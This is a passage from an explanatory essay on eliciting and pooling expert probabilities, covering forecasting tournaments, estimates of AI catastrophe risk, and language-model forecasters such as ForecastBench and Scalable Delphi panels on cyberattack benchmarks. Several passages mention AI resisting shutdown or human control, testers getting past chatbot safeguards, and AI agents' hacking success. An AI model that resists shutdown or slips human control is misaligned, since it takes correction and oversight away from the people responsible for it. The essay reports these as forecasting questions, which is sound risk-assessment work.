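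Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best ask for a prediction in the same subject as the real questions, such as a figure in an official report due next month. The next best ask for past results in the same subject that the experts haven't seen, or for predictions in a neighbouring subject. Past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Seed questions should also have the same format as the real ones. In two studies, experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other, and vice versa.

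For the chatbot company, a good seed question would be how many of 50 testers will get past a competitor's safeguard in a trial that reports next week. The number of customer complaints last year would be a much worse question, even though it concerns the same product. The organiser needs at least ten seed questions, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the experts have a full day. Seed questions should make experts weigh several uncertainties, as the real questions do, because a test of recall would mostly identify people with good memories.

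No seed question closely resembles a question about a disaster that has never happened. An organiser can test whether experts give sensible ranges for related quantities, such as how often attackers get past the first layer of a defence. This test may identify experts whose ranges are always too narrow, but it can't show who is right about the disaster.

The classical model is also designed for quantities. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but few people have used it, and it needs many more seed questions.

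The Brier score is the obvious alternative for yes-or-no events, but Cooke objects that a badly calibrated expert can get a better score than a perfectly calibrated one. He imagines two forecasters who each make 1,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. The second gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

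But the second forecaster's numbers are also more useful, because they separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Suppose a director takes a precaution whenever the stated chance of rain is above 50%. With the second forecaster, he takes it on exactly the days when it rains. With the first, he fails to take it on 125 rainy days and takes it needlessly on 125 dry ones. He would not do better with the first forecaster at any other threshold.

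### Combining single probabilities

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. If three experts put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 5% and 30%, the mean is 12% and the median is 5%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.061, or a probability of about 5.8%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead would give 5.3% for an accident and 87% for no accident, which don't add up to 100%.

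The table shows how each rule responds when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Rule | 1%, 5%, 30% | Lowest becomes 0.001% | Highest becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% | 11.7% | 32% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 0.6% | 14% |

Taking the mean of the experts' estimates makes sense if one expert is right about the danger and the organiser can't tell which one. When the probabilities are small, the mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, so one alarmist can raise it a lot, while one complacent expert can hardly lower it.

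Taking the median of the experts' estimates means assuming that the middle of the group is about right and that extreme answers are probably mistakes. This limits the influence of a careless or dishonest member, but also that of an expert who says 90% because she has found a real flaw.

The geometric mean of odds assumes that the experts are all estimating the same true value and are as likely to guess ten times too low as ten times too high. Its advantage is that new evidence has the same effect whether it is applied before or after pooling. If a test result makes an accident four times as likely relative to no accident, each expert's odds quadruple, and so do the pooled odds. With the ordinary mean, the order matters. Updating the experts first and then averaging gives 28%, while updating the 12% average gives 35%. The weakness of the geometric mean is that a single expert can pull the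 result close to zero, and anyone who says exactly 0% makes it zero.

The mean is usually the safer default when missing a harm would have very serious consequences. The organiser should choose the rule before she sees the estimates, because afterwards she could pick the rule that gives the decision she wants. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 10%, she would take it if she used the mean and skip it if she used either of the other two rules.

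She should also report the individual estimates. The panel above gave 1%, 5% and 30%, which have the same mean as three estimates of 12%. But with the panel's estimates, the director's decision depends on whether the third expert knows something the others don't, and he can ask her before he decides.

### Why some forecasters push the result towards 0 or 1

If experts have different evidence, their average can be too cautious. Suppose three analysts start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and each finds a separate clue that quadruples the odds of the event. Each now says 80%, and so does their average. But someone who knew all three clues would have odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is about 98%.

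Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 3 gives the right answer here. If all three analysts had found the same clue, the right power would be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Real groups fall between these two cases, so researchers choose the power that would have worked best on past questions.

Extremising can greatly understate small risks. Squaring the pooled odds of 0.061 turns 5.8% into 0.4%. This assumes that the experts' separate evidence pushed them down from 50%, but they may have started from a low base rate and moved up. Suppose three experts start at a base rate of 1%, and each finds a separate warning sign that raises her estimate to 5%. Someone who knew about all three signs would estimate 59%, while squaring the pooled odds would give 0.3%.

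An organiser who has given every expert the same evidence has little reason to extremise their combined probability (push it closer to 0 or 1). She would also need a record of similar questions to choose how far to push it, and she won't have one for rare accidents.

### What forecasting tournaments showed

The best evidence on pooling many people's probabilities comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, won it.

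The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without the short training course. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Because the assignment was random, the teams' advantage can't have come from better forecasters choosing to join them. The project pooled the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and then extremised the result. Extremising helped less with teams that already shared their evidence.

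After each year, the project moved roughly the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the first group had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the year they qualified, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. Those scores are on Brier's original doubled scale, so they correspond to about 0.13 and 0.19 on the scale used today.

Some of that gap must have been luck, since the project picked the winners after seeing their scores. But about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which luck can't explain. They also did better on questions 300 days away than ordinary forecasters did on questions 100 days away. It's harder to say why they did better, because they worked with other superforecasters and updated their forecasts often, so their results combine talent, effort and good teammates.

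Colson and Cooke see the Good Judgment Project as support for weighting experts by performance, because relying on superforecasters in effect gives zero weight to the other 98% of participants. The tournament shows that a record on past questions can identify people who will do well on similar new ones. But it had hundreds of questions, while an expert panel may have ten.

Nearly all the tournament's questions closed within a year, and most within months. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. The tournament's questions also mostly concerned events that had precedents and weren't extremely rare. Superforecasters therefore have a long record on forecasts like a 20% chance of an election result next spring, but not on forecasts like a 0.1% chance of a disaster within 30 years. They have also underestimated progress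 on some AI benchmarks only a year or two ahead.

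## Estimating events with no track record: AI catastrophe

Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within months. No forecaster has a record on human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it did. People still state probabilities for it, and politicians and journalists now regularly discuss "p(doom)", the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

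### More than 10% within ten years

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) He posted this the day after a colleague resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

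The statement gives an unmistakable event, a deadline and a number. Hubinger said part of the reason was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI smarter than any human) and is not clearly on track to have one.

But "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. Hubinger did not say how likely superintelligence is within ten years, or how likely it is to kill everyone if it arrives, so readers can't see how changing either assumption would affect the total. He also didn't say whether he expects governments to intervene. If he does, the risk without intervention is higher than his figure. A short post has little room for these details, but readers can't check the estimate without them.

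Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has called a 10% risk of AI catastrophe "not unreasonable". The Financial Times columnist Tim Harford quotes him as adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Philip Tetlock, made a much more careful attempt in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them and revised them. The institute rewarded both accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

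The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

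The AI experts disagreed with one another even more. A quarter of them gave 12% or higher and another quarter gave 0.25% or lower, a nearly fiftyfold gap, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight. You can therefore infer little about someone's estimate from the fact that she is an AI expert.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during months of argument. Some participants later blamed the format. One said that replies to his notes often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the details.

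The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Roughly half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases too, so some of the disagreement probably reflects how dangerous people think the world is.

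The wording of a question can matter far more than any of this. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate a thousandfold, so it would be worth asking experts in both formats.

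### Twenty-two people who disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a closer discussion that the organisers held in April and May 2023. They picked 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about it. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert spent 31.

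The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 90% of people would not count if humanity later recovered.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Outside events accounted for part of this small change. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

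The discussion did help narrow down the source of the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of it. The groups also differed little in what they expected over the next few years. The organisers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether a testing organisation would find that an AI could operate independently and resist attempts to shut it down. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

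The groups' estimates for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents and put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

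### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

The mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 5%, the choice between these two methods determines whether to take it, even though the evidence about AI is the same in both cases.

Neither rule fits this case well. The two groups reasoned from different views of how the world works, which counts against the geometric mean. The ordinary mean depends heavily on the weights, and the only reason to weight the groups equally is that the organisers recruited 11 people for each side. If the sceptics got three-quarters of the weight, the ordinary mean would be 5% and the geometric mean about 0.5%.

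### Two newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026, the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It also asked people to assume a pace of progress. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the "rapid" one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

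The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Readers can weight the two answers by their own view of how fast AI will progress. Even with rapid progress, the median expert gave only 5% by 2050, although that deadline is 14 years later than the one for Hubinger's figure and the event is much less extreme than killing everyone.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher numbers from a Delphi study of 272 experts. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, and for each one they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five possible levels of harm by 2030. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic". The highest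 average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That estimate fell to 12% when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safety measures.

"Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or serious harm to democracy or privacy. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from online crime in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though AI was responsible for only some of the 2025 losses.

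The answer format may also have raised the estimates. An expert who had no idea how severe the harm would be, and so spread her points evenly, would give 20% to "catastrophic". The experts' average answers for the top risks leaned towards severe harm, so they weren't just spreading points evenly. But few people would assign a tenth of a point, so a panel using this format was unlikely to report 0.1%.

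Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake. At 10% each, that would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate this chance and that the risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under two of them. Saeri and colleagues add that their experts are specialists with no forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their peers.

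| Exercise | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| 2023 collaboration | AI causes extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | Worried experts 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| 2026 panel | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| 2025 Delphi study | Dangerous AI capabilities kill over a million people, cost over $100 billion or do comparable harm | 2030 | Experts 21.5% |

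Anyone who quotes a figure from the last column without the second can make the experts look either calm or terrified.

### What forecasters got wrong about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI did better than expected on three tests of language models and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given these results.

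| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But they were not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If the least likely result had guaranteed the other three, the chance would have been 2.3%. On this view, one piece of bad luck caused all four misses, and the forecasters' future estimates should be sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

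The less comforting explanation is that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened and adjust a little. This works well in politics, where most things stay the same from year to year, but it may work badly in AI, where computing power and investment keep growing fast. The experts did better on all four questions, which fits this explanation.

In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a rule that continued the current trend.

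So I would still use base rates for AI, but the base rate should be the recent rate of improvement rather than the level AI has already reached. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will help show whether forecasters are still erring in the same direction.

The institute found almost no link between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Neither group can therefore claim that its record supports its view of extinction, and the superforecasters' record doesn't show that they are underestimating the risk of catastrophe as well.

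The 2026 panel gives a rough idea of how much a mistake about the speed of progress could matter. Suppose someone accepts the median expert's estimates of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. Ignoring intermediate speeds, her overall estimate is 3.6%. If recent surprises persuade her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, her estimate nearly doubles to 6.8%, but the two sides in the 2023 collaboration differed by a factor of more than 150.

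### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their essay in October 2026 with a new preface, in which they write that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to governments relying on probabilities of extinction from AI, but not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a tested theory or her own forecasting record. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often large ones occur. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. No one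 has a tested theory for predicting those outcomes either.

The forecaster's record can't help either, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and states it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never states a probability below 1%, so she calls a one-in-a-million risk 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly, it would take around a hundred million. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold for her whole career without it showing in her record.

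They also give reasons to expect exaggeration. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and then spend their days with others who agree. This seems right to me, although sceptics also choose whom they spend time with. Another of their reasons is weaker. They point out that a forecaster who is unsure of the true probability gets the best expected score by stating the average of her range, which can be well above the middle. Stating the average isn't exaggeration, because it is the right number to use for a decision, as with the engineer's pump.

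Their last argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they can examine, and "some experts feel it is 10%" isn't one. Policymakers also may not know how to interpret the number. For example, Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

### Why decisions still need a figure

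A government that lets AI development continue is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, even if nobody states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also judge the risk implicitly when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, because this is a claim about the same probabilities they call unknowable. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader of the essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

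They would answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but someone who thinks the danger is serious could just as reasonably put the burden on the companies creating it, and statistics can't settle who is right.

For some decisions the disagreement hardly matters. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration called a 1% risk high, and another participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death. Even a sceptic's forecast of 0.12% by 2100 works out at about 1 in 64,000 a year. That is roughly 150 times the limit of 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues used for events that kill only 1,000 people in their sketch of a safety case. The comparison is loose, since the sketch concerns one developer's system and the forecast concerns all AI, but a risk as low as the sceptic's forecast can still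 justify a good deal of spending on safety.

A decades-long halt to AI development, by contrast, could deprive the world of an enormous amount, including medical advances. Whether it is worthwhile could easily depend on whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, and I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown which number to believe.

Another reader of their essay pointed out that a low estimate of AI risk may assume a great deal of safety work, so it doesn't show that the work is unnecessary. Similarly, if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, which would make the overall chance of a fatal impact lower than if nobody tried. Estimators can address this problem by asking for the probability with and without a particular policy, as the Delphi study did in a crude way.

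### Scoring smaller events

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but smaller disasters are likely to come sooner and happen more often. Members of the 2026 panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. Their answers imply a roughly one in three chance of such an event by 2035, which is soon enough for most of the forecasters to learn whether they were right.

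Here the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, so they don't simply give low numbers for anything to do with AI. Harford describes a newer project in which AI systems forecast a series of death tolls, from a thousand people up to a tenth of humanity, and he argues that we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones.

It is unclear how much we can learn about the risk of AI catastrophe from smaller AI disasters. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal objects that AI has caused too few deaths to draw a trend from, and that any trend would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about. Asteroids of every size obey the same physics, but an AI error that shuts down a power grid may have little in common with a superintelligent AI that resists human control. A good record of forecasting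 small AI disasters would be useful evidence that someone understands how AI goes wrong now, but the largest step, from those failures to catastrophe, would still depend on judgment.

### Conditional questions about early signs

An estimator can also ask people what would change their minds. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She names a reassuring event she thinks has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and says her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These answers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. If she had said her estimate would stay at 25% without the event, the average would be about 21%, and she would have to revise at least one of her numbers.

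The expert has now made a forecast that people can check in 2030 and committed to a response, which makes it harder for her to explain the result away. A government could also commit in advance, for example to requiring licences for the largest models if the event hasn't happened by then.

Finding good questions is the hard part. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. A useful question needs both an uncertain answer and a large effect on estimates, because asking about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen changes people's estimates very little on average.

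Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict large numbers of people by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The factor of nine is very uncertain because it is based on quick judgments by only eight people.

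Knowing the answer to the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a poor response to them, would be only about 6% as valuable as knowing whether extinction would happen. For the best of the popular questions, the figure was 0.3%. People who disagree about extinction today will probably still disagree in 2030, though some may have changed their views.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

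When nobody can ever check the answer to a question, forecasters need some other reason to make an effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams and paying each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she believes the other team is careful and well informed, her best guess at its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

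They tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to predict other people's forecasts were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The method is meant for questions like these, because the real effect of such a policy is very hard to establish even afterwards.

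The method can fail if forecasters expect each other to be lazy. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they share a prize only if they agree. They can all win by saying zero. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who is known to work hard can prevent this, because the others then have to work hard to match her answer.

Private information is another difficulty, since a forecaster has no reason to use a fact that she thinks the other team has missed. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

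Shared bias is harder to deal with. If a forecaster expects the other team to be too pessimistic, she earns more by giving a forecast that is too pessimistic herself. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong track records are unlikely to be badly biased, but no one has a track record of forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the 2022 tournament's medians are now public, so a forecaster could repeat them and expect others to do the same. Future panels might then agree closely without having learned anything about the risk.

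The tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. That is slight evidence for the lower figures, but it may show only that they knew the other participants well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the approach would be useful even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. Within that range, it could help a government that has to decide on a proposed safety rule estimate whether the rule would reduce AI-assisted cyberattacks, before anyone can observe the result.

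## Using language models as estimators

All the methods so far need a lot of skilled people's time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch uses large language models to produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. By the end of 2026, the best language-model systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence about how well they estimate the quantities used in an AI risk assessment.

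### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model's training data ends months before most people use it, so on its own it has no recent news. Developers therefore put it inside a program, known as a scaffold, that takes it through a series of research steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how the system of one start-up, Cassi AI, works:

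1. It generates sub-questions and search queries.
2. It retrieves recent pages and filters out those that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used FutureSearch's system to estimate the probability that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three estimates could be wrong for the same reason.

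*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) draws together 11 analyses by Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots. At first, the choice of underlying model mattered most. A good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models, and removing search in a live test made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. Averaging several forecasts also helps, especially if they come from different companies' models.

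Many developers then recalibrate the result:

new odds = a × (old odds)^b

They choose *a* and *b* to fit questions that have already resolved. If *a* is 1 and *b* is above 1, this is the same as extremising. Recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Some developers also cap the probabilities, because bots sometimes treat an open question as resolved and give a near-certain answer. Recalibration, like extremising, helps little with rare disasters.

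### What "matches top humans" covers

A tester can score a model on thousands of past questions in a day, but the model may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them while searching. Telling it to ignore what it has learned doesn't work. Comparisons are more trustworthy when they use questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of language models with human forecasters. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is a weaker finding than showing that the systems and superforecasters were equally accurate.

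The human data in the comparison are limited. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The language models answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their method. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasts, but the institute also lists the old human data as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

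People and machines could also see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculated how much seeing the price helped, using ForecastBench's scale, on which always forecasting 50% scores about 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
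| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for testing all 527 at once. The basic models had no access to news, so their score of 51.5 understates what a good system could do without a price. Still, an estimator of AI harm will rarely have a market price to start from, and the ForecastBench result is weak evidence of how the best systems would do without one.

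Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which a team of professional forecasters competes each season against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points per question behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap was 0.26 points. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind, so adding weak forecasters to an average can make it much less accurate.

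A bot also won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, in September 2026. Other bots came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at about 15%. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

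These results cover precisely worded questions that resolve within months, often with plenty of news or data about them, unlike the question of whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon.

### Scalable Delphi

A risk model also needs quantities that no single outcome can confirm, such as the chance that an attacker with given skills breaks into a given target. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models can estimate such quantities by replacing the experts in a Delphi study.

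The panel consists of five runs of the same model, each with a different persona. For cyberattacks, the personas include a malware specialist, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The rounds follow the usual Delphi pattern, except that another run of the model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and arguments. The organiser takes the mean or median of the final estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on seed questions from three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other results and asked it to estimate the missing one. This test used a single round, so it did not measure the benefits of discussion.

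The estimates of the two most advanced models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the visible results gave errors two to four times as large.

| Benchmark | Average error (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average | Correlation with full information | Correlation with names hidden |
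|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7, 6.1 points | 12.3 points | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Cybench | 4.5, 4.9 points | 20.0 points | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| CyberGym | 5.6, 4.9 points | 16.7 points | 0.92 | −0.40 |

The correlations in the table compare agents on the same type of task. For BountyBench, this correlation is 0.71. Its overall correlation is higher, 0.95 to 0.97, partly because it also reflects easily predicted differences between types of task, such as agents patching security holes far more often than they detect them.

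When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their accuracy. The negative correlations arise because someone who knows only the other scores will guess near their average, and that average is lower when the hidden score is high.

The names seem to have helped because the models used general knowledge of which AI systems are stronger, not because they had memorised the results. Memorisation is unlikely for BountyBench and CyberGym, which came out after both models' training data ended. Cybench is older, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its results without any other information. The models' errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, roughly three to four times as large as the panel's.

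That knowledge is least useful for a new system. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown to the panel. A developer who wants to know what its most capable model can do is in this position.

### Ranges that miss the truth

The panels' ranges were much worse than their best guesses, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The human experts' 80% ranges in the four-question studies contained the true value 68% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat the models' ranges as confidence intervals.

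Agreement within a panel is also a poor guide to how uncertain an estimate is. In a study of ransomware, first estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. An organiser who wants to gauge uncertainty should therefore look at the first round and at a second company's model.

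### Comparison with three human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely someone was to succeed in developing malware with help from AI models of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 percentage points on average. But that panel's estimates differed from a second human panel's by 16.6 points, and nobody knows which panel was right.

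The ransomware study by Steve Barrett and colleagues collected estimates of ten quantities. The models' estimates were close to the experts' for probabilities but not for counts. This table gives the final medians for the most capable model in the study.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

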